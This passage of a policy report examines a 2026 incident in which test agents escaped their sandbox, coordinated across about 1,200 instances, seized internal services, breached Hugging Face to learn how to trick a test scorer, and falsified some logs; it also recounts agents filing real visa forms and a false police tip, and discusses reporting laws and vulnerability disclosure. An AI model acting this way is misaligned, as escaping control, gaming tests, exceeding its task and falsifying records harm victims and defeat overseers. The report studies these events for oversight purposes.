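An exchange can pass on only what somebody has already worked out, and working it out may take evidence from more than one company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Establishing what had happened took evidence from both companies, because Hugging Face had records of the intrusion but did not know who was behind it, while OpenAI had records of its agents but did not know they had attacked another company. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

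### How two companies found that they had the same incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on an isolated test environment to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 shows that its staff saw parts of the problem weeks before the attack:

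| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission and left each other messages | One team at OpenAI noticed some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run | On-call staff investigated and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service, shut it down, made repairs and resumed testing | The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the importance of the agents' messages |
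| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut it off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The attacker's identity was still a mystery |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was safe | Neither company made the connection |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate agents inside its own systems | OpenAI saw no link to Hugging Face |
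| 20 July | The companies compared what they had found | Both now knew |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public knew |

The companies made the connection partly by luck. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face so it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had used them, and it had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Even the alert that started OpenAI's search was about the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems.

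The two security teams might have made the connection several days sooner if they had compared records when they first spoke, but it is unclear whether Hugging Face had found the server name by then. OpenAI's report dates that first contact to 17 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

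An earlier match could have stopped the agents sooner inside OpenAI, where they kept breaking into internal systems until 19 July. It would not have protected Hugging Face, which had already cut them off. OpenAI might have prevented the whole attack, without a partner's help, by responding more strongly to the alerts in June and early July. The company accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

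Hugging Face mainly contributed by detecting, stopping and reconstructing the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how it used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours rather than days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the attack commands in the logs because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. OpenAI later gave the company access to a programme that offers its models to approved security teams. This access would have been more useful before the attack, and a partnership could arrange it in advance.

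Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. It then investigated alongside OpenAI, whose agents had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

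OpenAI took longer than Hugging Face to explain itself publicly. By late July, Hugging Face had published a detailed reconstruction, while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points, as Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Executives at other AI companies were pressing OpenAI for details, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The 37-page report appeared on 26 August. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini found it less technical than Hugging Face's account and noted that it omitted the exact instructions given to the agents.

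### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI brought in outside help. The security company CrowdStrike helped check what the agents had done inside both companies' networks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, examined why the agents had done it.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked them to include the last question. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models,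 worth roughly $400,000.

The investigators read agents' unedited reasoning and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data and trust that they received all of it.

OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's run, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could easily have missed agents that saw the plan and took no part. After the investigators raised the problem, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a larger set, selected by whether an agent had used the message board. To check the final collection of about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents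 in the collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because of this check, readers did not have to rely on OpenAI's word alone that the evidence was nearly complete.

The investigation found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified entries.

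The investigators also found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had not earned. This corrected the explanation OpenAI (2026) gave in its July announcement, that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, so storing the answers more securely would not have removed their main reason for breaking in.

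The agreed scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how much damage the agents had done, and whether OpenAI's repairs would work. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, so they could not check its claims. They also could not rule out that agents had altered some of the evidence, because the agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems after 13 July, when the period under investigation ended.

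Three people could not read all the material in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. This was another weakness, and they expect that some errors remain. US agencies' October guidance recommends having people verify the key facts and cross-checking them with models from a different family.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a general description of the terms. The investigators could state whether it had removed anything important, and they said that it had not, except where the report noted it. Investigators who depend on companies' invitations have a reason to soften their criticism. These investigators admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some decisions during drafting, but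 they stand by their conclusions.

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports complaints that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on small organisations such as METR and Redwood instead of established incident-response firms. That criticism is only partly fair to OpenAI, which also used CrowdStrike. An investigation of this kind needs people who can trace an intrusion through a network and people who can interpret the reasoning of 1,300 agents, which is a different skill. The lack of independence is a more serious problem, and hiring a better-known firm would not solve it if the developer still set the questions and controlled the text.

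### Finding out late and telling people late

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day that it found the connection. News reports criticised OpenAI for the time it took, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts from the start of the attack. Almost all of that delay came from OpenAI failing to notice what its agents were doing.

OpenAI's agents accessed an Australian government website, a Medicare statistics portal, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Australia's social services agency uses the portal, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. OpenAI took about two months to notice the access. It then knew it had something to report, but at least ten more days passed before it told the government, and the agency could not start checking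 its own records during that time.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was meant to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load in May and again in August, the model found the real form on the department's website and used that instead. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

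Anthropic deserves credit for reporting this voluntarily, since the department might never have traced 20 unfinished forms to an AI company. But voluntary reports can be slow. The first applications dated from May, about five months before the public heard of them. In another case from the same disclosures, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months, most of which, as with the applications, passed before Anthropic knew what had happened.

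A reporting deadline usually runs from the moment a company discovers an incident. It might have shortened the second delay in the Australian case, but it would have made little difference to Hugging Face or the Philadelphia police. It can even favour a company with poor monitoring, because a company that discovers an incident later can also report it later. To shorten the whole delay between an incident and its report, companies also have to look for incidents.

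### Ten practices for handling an incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published the guidance that contains the definitions of a control incident and a near miss. It sets out ten practices in five stages:

| Stage | Practice | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access they need, limit contact between them, and build ways to stop them quickly |
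| Prepare | 2. Readiness | Define levels of severity, run drills, let outsiders report problems, and use independent auditors |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, the harness, the computers and the network |
| Detect | 4. Protecting the monitors | Keep agents away from monitors and logs, and test the monitors by attacking them |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserve models, test environments and logs, and have people verify key facts |
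| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the agents involved, pause similar ones, and cancel any login details they obtained |
| Recover | 7. Safe restart | Check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Tell everyone whose systems the agents compromised or exploited |
| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal duties, then share further details voluntarily |
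| Report | 10. The public | Publish details early where appropriate |

Most of this advice concerns work that a company does alone. It would have applied to several of OpenAI's decisions before the attack. On 27 June, practice 6 would have been a reason to stop the run. On 7 July, practice 7 would have required OpenAI to show that its repairs would have stopped the agents' earlier actions, perhaps by replaying those actions. A replay might still have missed the next escape, because the agents used a different, previously unknown flaw.

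Practice 8 covers everyone whose systems the agents compromised or exploited, including those who were not the final target. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also used accounts on four other services, so OpenAI had to notify those services as well. National Law Review adds that a company should share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' own responders. If an agent entered a hospital's purchasing system, for example, the hospital's staff would need to know which accounts the agent used, and when, so that they could search their logs. The company should then share the lessons with other developers and with providers of test environments and infrastructure.

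Under Practice 9, companies should first meet their legal duties, then tell NIST's AI centre and the NSA what the agent did without permission and why. For the Hugging Face breach, a conventional report would list the systems, data and login details involved, while the additional report would explain that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program. Another company could use that explanation even if it had none of the same software.

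The Vanguard USA describes Practice 10 as sharing details with the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible". Early accounts are often wrong. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the attack had lasted, which datasets it involved and the role of outside parties. Dubach still thinks Hugging Face expressed the right degree of certainty in its first notice. The notice described what the company had confirmed and what it was still checking, so readers could act on it, for instance by replacing their passwords.

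Legal advice may discourage companies from sharing their findings. The guidance does not address legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. National Law Review suggests that companies run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve this protection. In July, outside experts including CrowdStrike assisted OpenAI's lawyers. A company that wants to keep its findings privileged will be reluctant to send them to a victim, two agencies and the public. It could reduce the problem by keeping legal advice separate from a factual timeline and sharing only the timeline.

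### Which laws required a report?

The ten practices are voluntary. Three sets of laws go further by making developers of the most advanced models report certain incidents:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025 |
| Main trigger | Death or injury from stolen models or loss of control; catastrophic harm; certain kinds of deception by a model | Similar to California's | Serious harm to people, property or rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
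| Usual deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | Two to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Hugging Face breach | Below the threshold, according to state officials | Too early to apply | OpenAI notified EU authorities |

The breach was one of the most serious known failures of control over AI agents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, reports that officials nevertheless concluded that California's SB 53 did not require a report. Their conclusion is understandable given the law's wording. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

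The closest fit is the provision on deception, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, except in tests designed to bring out such deception. The agents did falsify some records, and ExploitGym was a test of hacking rather than deception. However, the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and reasonable people could disagree about whether these small falsifications do.

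New York's law had not taken effect in July. Its shorter deadline will apply only to incidents that meet its definition. Since that definition is close to California's, a similar breach in 2027 might not have to be reported there either.

The EU rules fit the case better. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. If the five days began on 20 July, when OpenAI found the connection, they ended on 25 July. GovAI confirms that OpenAI notified the EU, but OpenAI may not have been required to, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that it never intended to release. GovAI also points out that the EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with the rest of the industry.

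These laws would also not cover most of the failures that matter to an ordinary deployer. If a hospital's agent paid a fraudster £4,000, the loss would not count as a catastrophe under any of the three. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from developers, victims, researchers and government testers, even though several places already required reporting.

### The Super Intelligence Force

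The US government added another channel on 4 October, when President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI's security risks. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. Hoefer says the Force is interested in breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) as well as the control incidents that the October practices describe. In early November, he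 said the government was still building its reporting system.

The demand for immediate disclosure is stronger than the invitation in the October practices, but companies cannot easily follow it without more detail. They need to know which incidents qualify, whether near misses count, and whether "immediately" means after the first alert or after confirming the cause. On 19 July, OpenAI knew that agents were misbehaving in its own systems but did not know that Hugging Face was involved. A useful process would let a company report what it knows at the time and add the rest later.

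Geller's main criticism is that the Force gave no visible role to CISA, which already receives reports of cybersecurity incidents and works regularly with infrastructure operators. The government had not excluded CISA from AI incidents altogether, since CISA helped write the October practices less than two weeks after Trump announced the Force. But if an agent broke into a hospital's systems, its developer might have to report to CISA by law, send further details to NIST and the NSA, and also use the Force's channel. Each office could then have a slightly different account of the incident. A single form that reached every relevant office would solve much of this problem.

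### Should there be an independent investigator?

GovAI recommends that governments require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, so that companies cannot refuse them. It points to the Hugging Face case, where the voluntary investigation produced useful lessons but left important questions open because its scope was limited. No law would have required even that investigation. GovAI would also require developers to preserve certain data, make it easier to trace an agent to its operator, plan repairs and share what they learn. Regulators would check that the repairs took place.

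GovAI proposes extending reporting to near misses and to failures during training, testing and internal use. Staff found the takeover of OpenAI's internal service on 5 July, six days before the attack on Hugging Face. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to report the takeover before the attack. Outsiders could hardly have completed an investigation in six days, but senior staff might have learned of the problem because of the duty to report, and they could have kept the tests switched off.

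Members of Congress have proposed two bodies that could carry out investigations. Senator Ed Markey introduced the bill for the first, a five-member board, in September, as Johnson (2026) reported in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the board could issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to provide evidence, and would have to publish its findings. It would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses.

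A Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives proposed a different board on 18 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* describes their bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would place the board inside CISA. A majority of members would have to approve each investigation, and the board could not punish companies or assign legal liability. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, links the proposal to a series of technology outages. Having supporters in both parties may improve the bill's chances of passing, but Markey's board would be better able to investigate a company that refused to cooperate.

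The US has already tried a weaker version, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022 and depended on voluntary cooperation. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone companies. Members of a new board inside the same department could also be dismissed unless they had some protection against it.

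Either board might also define its work too narrowly, because both bills concentrate on cybersecurity incidents. The visa applications and the false police tip involved no conventional intrusion, so they could fall outside the boards' work even though an agent did something nobody had told it to do.

One objection is that investigations take too much computing and time. Even the narrow METR and Redwood inquiry needed a large amount of computing, and METR acknowledged that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Some AI company researchers think that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer, according to Johnson. No board could examine them all. Supporters can reply that a few thorough investigations could give every developer lessons that each would otherwise have to learn separately.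 METR suggests starting with narrower inquiries that establish the basic facts quickly. The board would still need a good way to choose cases, and reports of near misses could help by showing which failures keep recurring.

Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep transcripts private. Transcripts can reveal how a developer trains its models, and they may contain a victim's passwords or instructions for an attack. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood to quote only 30 excerpts of the agents' original reasoning. But an investigator can see more than it publishes, and the ROOT CAUSE Act includes rules to protect sensitive material. The company under investigation should be able to explain what it wants removed and why, but the board should make the final decision.

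The hardest objection is that investigations could make companies less candid. Hoefer points out that an honest report, like the logs that SAFE's members would preserve, could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Companies might respond by writing less down or by defining incidents narrowly. To address this, GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and honestly.

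An overly broad safe harbour would be unfair to victims. Hugging Face should not lose the right to seek compensation because OpenAI promptly filed a report. US aviation law offers a reasonable compromise. Courts cannot use the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but the parties can still use the underlying facts. Under a similar rule for an AI board, a court could use a company's logs but not the board's judgement about the cause.

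Compulsory investigations would probably discourage some voluntary disclosures. But companies already fail to disclose cases they do not consider serious, such as the takeover of the German wiki site. An investigator who could act only when invited would not have known about that case until Reuters reported it.

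## Finding and repairing software flaws with infrastructure operators

Investigators can identify which flaw an agent used, but repairing it is often another organisation's job. When OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July 2026, they used a previously unknown flaw in ordinary software. OpenAI could retrain its models, watch them more closely and block that route, but removing such a flaw from every copy of a program usually requires its maintainers.

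A flaw that an agent finds in someone else's software is different from a fault in the agent's own behaviour, such as splitting orders. The agent may be working exactly as its operator intended, because security teams now ask agents to search for such flaws.

Flaws in other programs matter to agent security because agents run on those programs. A company that wants to confine an agent can run it in a sandbox, an enclosed part of a computer with no permitted route to anything outside. Anthropic (2026) has published flaws that its models found, including some in Firecracker and runc, which companies use to build sandboxes, and in Linux, the operating system underneath many of them. An agent able to find and exploit such a flaw might escape its sandbox, even if its deployer had set its permissions carefully.

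### One flaw, from discovery to repair

By May 2026, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report, describes a flaw the model found in wolfSSL, which billions of devices use to secure their connections. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificate that proves a website's identity and set up a fake bank site that looked genuine.

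wolfSSL now has a patch. Findings like this one reach maintainers through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells them privately and gives them time to prepare a fix before announcing the flaw. In Anthropic's process, the model first produces a candidate, which may be a real flaw or a false alarm. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it and judges how serious it is. If the flaw is real, Anthropic or the firm checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the maintainers.

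Removing duplicates is hard when a model produces tens of thousands of candidate flaws. In November, Anthropic lowered its total of reported flaws after finding that many duplicated others on its list (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

By convention, the finder waits 90 days before publishing a flaw. If the maintainers release a patch sooner, the finder usually publishes about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. Many flaws also receive a number on the CVE list.

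The wolfSSL patch protects a hospital only once it is installed on the hospital's equipment. If an infusion pump contains wolfSSL, the pump's manufacturer has to add the corrected code to its software, test it and release an update. The hospital then has to take the pump out of use to install the update, and it may not know that the pump contains wolfSSL. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) points out that infrastructure operators often lack information about how a flaw could affect them.

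CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* covers medical devices and industrial control systems, and aims to have the finder, the manufacturer and the agency announce a flaw at the same time.

### Where repairs fall behind

AI has made it much faster to find flaws, but people still do most of the work of confirming and fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public count for open-source software. On 2 November 2026 it stood as follows:

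| Stage | Flaws | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Anthropic, before anyone had checked them |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Outside security firms that Anthropic engaged |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | The same firms |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Anthropic |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | Anthropic, from maintainers' replies |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 | Anthropic, as far as it knows |
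| Patch installed by users | Unknown | Nobody |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. In October it launched a free scanning service that works similarly for projects that sign up. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, notes that these reports arrive faster but may contain errors.

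The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed. That figure includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic prioritizes the most serious findings, so the rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates the firms have not reviewed.

Only about 12% of the reported flaws had a known patch. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, a July post by the disclosure specialist Katie Moussouris, puts the number of patches at 97. If that number was current in July, maintainers have since fixed about 150 flaws a month. If it dates from May, when Anthropic first published its counts, the rate is nearer 100. At these rates, fixing the other 4,458 reported flaws would take two and a half to four years, even if Anthropic reported no more. The estimate is rough because Anthropic misses some fixes and some of the unchecked reports are probably false alarms.

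Repairs go much faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also controls the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Anthropic's commercial scanning tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code, within three weeks. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

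Much of the delay therefore arises when a flaw passes from one organisation to another. A partnership can shorten this delay by removing duplicates and false alarms before they reach the maintainers. But it can't increase the time volunteers have for repairs unless it also provides money or engineers. Moussouris recommends that governments fund the maintainers who do the repairs.

Outsiders can check much less about the flaws that companies find in their own products. Anthropic's partners reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Infobae's *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la IA Mythos de Anthropic para detectar* (2026) gives a later total of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The figure is Anthropic's, but Infobae took it from a security company's article, and it comes without a count of how many flaws were repaired.

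Even the public counts have needed outside scrutiny. In June, the security company VulnCheck found that Anthropic had claimed 88 security advisories, while its dashboard had shown only 27 fixed flaws for nearly three weeks. The November edition is much fuller.

### The government's clearinghouse

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with any AI companies and infrastructure operators that chose to join. The Treasury leads, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out three functions:

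1. Coordinate scanning, so that participants do not waste effort searching the same programs.
2. Find flaws and confirm that they are real.
3. Decide which repairs should come first and help distribute the patches.

The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. Officials said it was already taking in and validating flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. It receives reports through VINCE, a disclosure platform run with Carnegie Mellon University. In August, CISA and the Treasury added software to check incoming reports and remove duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but cannot order a company to make them.

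The Treasury is an unusual choice of leader. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which partly explains the choice. But Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that disclosure depends on trust, which researchers and software makers have built with CISA and Carnegie Mellon's coordination centre over decades. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reports that CISA would typically take a leading role in such work, but the administration had cut its staff and funding. CISA helps run the clearinghouse, which answers some of this criticism but does not fix the agency's staff shortage.

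Specialists expect little from coordinated scanning, because independent researchers will keep searching wherever they like. Moussouris thinks stopping government agencies from duplicating each other's scans would be a more realistic gain. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, says checking whether flaws are real has also become less of a problem as organisations have learned to use the new models.

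The clearinghouse can help more with repairs. Government agencies know which industries foreign hackers and criminals are targeting, which can help a maintainer with 50 open reports decide where to start. They can also tell operators how to protect equipment that has no patch. However, a single national list of priorities would not suit everyone. Moussouris points out that a hospital, a bank and a federal agency may each need to install patches in a different order.

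Industry groups had already started three programmes (Akrites, Athena and Lightwell) that do some of the same work. Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, sees no need for the government to step in. Lorenc, whose company started Athena, hopes the programmes can work together. If they can't, a researcher who finds a flaw may have to decide which of four offices to tell first.

Membership in the clearinghouse is voluntary, and the White House did not name the members at launch, though Anthropic has said it would take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. At launch, the clearinghouse also relied on a law that protects companies from liability when they share this kind of information. That law was due to expire on 30 September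 2026, and an official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" unless Congress renewed it.

The agencies do not appear to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has received, confirmed or helped to repair. A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive found Gold Eagle's value still unclear. Moussouris advised the government to measure repair times before and after the launch. Without that baseline, nobody could tell whether faster patching came from Gold Eagle, the industry programmes or better AI tools.

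### A tempting store of unpatched flaws

A clearinghouse that attracts many reports will hold details of serious flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Moussouris calls this a "bug jackpot", because one break-in could give an attacker what would otherwise take a thousand. She also mentions that login keys belonging to CISA sat in a public code repository for six months. When Gold Eagle launched, its administrators were still building a system to share details of flaws without leaks.

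Stores of unpatched flaws already exist. Anthropic holds details of thousands of them, and Carnegie Mellon's coordination centre handled sensitive reports long before Gold Eagle. Still, a national store gives attackers another target and may collect the most valuable flaws. The danger depends on how much it keeps and for how long. It could keep full details only for flaws that need national coordination, and delete its copy once the affected operators have installed the patch.

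Partners can keep individual flaws secret and still be accountable to the public. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can check that they match it. Gold Eagle could also publish hashes, along with totals, without helping attackers.

heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* raises a different concern. The order does not require public disclosure, so the NSA, an intelligence agency, could control flaws that it learns about through the clearinghouse. CISA says that Gold Eagle's reports feed its established disclosure process, whose purpose is to get flaws fixed. But nothing in the order forbids an agency from keeping a flaw for its own use, and a company might reasonably want that assurance before it joins.

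### Early access for trusted defenders

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let defenders use a powerful model before attackers could get one as good. The first partners included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access to its*). Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The project had about 50 partners by May and added roughly 150 more in over 15 countries in June (Yeni Şafak, 2026, *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure*). OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak.

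The executive order gives the government a role in such arrangements. The NSA decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order rules out any licensing requirement. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

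Early access favours the firms that receive it, and Anthropic initially left out some important defenders. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) described frustration among companies that supply operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as pumping water. Duke Energy and other utilities gained access only in late summer, after asking for months.

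Anthropic argues that many other organisations rely on its first partners' software, so a repair at Microsoft also protects a small hospital. This is a good reason to start with large software makers. It would also have supported including makers of control equipment from the beginning, since they too have many customers who depend on them. Anthropic added Dragos and Hitachi, which both work on operational technology, in June.

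Publishing the admission criteria and reserving places in the first group for each essential sector would be a better remedy for unequal access than giving everyone the model at once, which would also have given it to attackers. Without these measures, well-connected firms may have an advantage. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* suggests that developers who engage early with the government may be able to shape the networks of trusted partners.

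Defenders also need access to AI models during an attack. Hugging Face lost time in July because commercial models refused to analyse its attack logs. The next month, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a letter urging frontier AI companies to give defenders their most capable response models during major incidents (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

### Operators that cannot patch quickly

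Faster discovery could leave small operators worse off if they can't install the repairs. Publishing a flaw or a patch can show attackers where to look, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. Some electricity control systems run decades-old software. Infrastructure also cannot tolerate long interruptions, so it is difficult to shut systems down for patching (Hitachi, 2026).

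Other precautions can protect operators while they wait. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, advises organisations to block outside access to their most sensitive networks (TechCentral.ie, *Anthropic warns of growing cyber threat as AI discovers software vulnerabilities*). A flaw in a pump's controller is much less dangerous if an attacker cannot reach the controller. This advice helps only if the operator knows which equipment is on which network and has somebody to change the connections.

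Anthropic's more recent work tries to provide some of that help. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but acknowledged that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, launched on 8 October, combines access to models with on-site engineers and research on attackers. Johnson lists 11 participating companies, including Dragos, Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. Working through suppliers makes sense for small utilities, which can benefit from a safer product without running the model themselves. It is too early to judge the programme, which is starting with a small group of providers to learn which methods work.

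In June, Anthropic had also announced up to $15 million in credits for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. StateScoop reports that smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each. If every award were that large, the money would reach 150 of the tens of thousands of governments in the United States. The credits pay for the use of Claude, so a town that lacks staff to install patches would still need to find that staff.

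The most important measure is how long serious flaws remain in operators' equipment. Anthropic counts the patches that maintainers release but warns that users may not have installed them widely. Utilities and hospitals have that information, so Gold Eagle could ask a sample of them when they installed each important patch and compare those dates with the patches' release dates.

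## Testing agents jointly

The hospital's purchasing agent could obey hidden text on a supplier's page even with every available patch installed, because this weakness comes from the model's behaviour and the agent's permissions. Testers usually find such weaknesses by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. A red team hired by the hospital alone would see only the finished product and might know only a few kinds of attack, and joint tests try to fill these gaps.

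### What each partner brings

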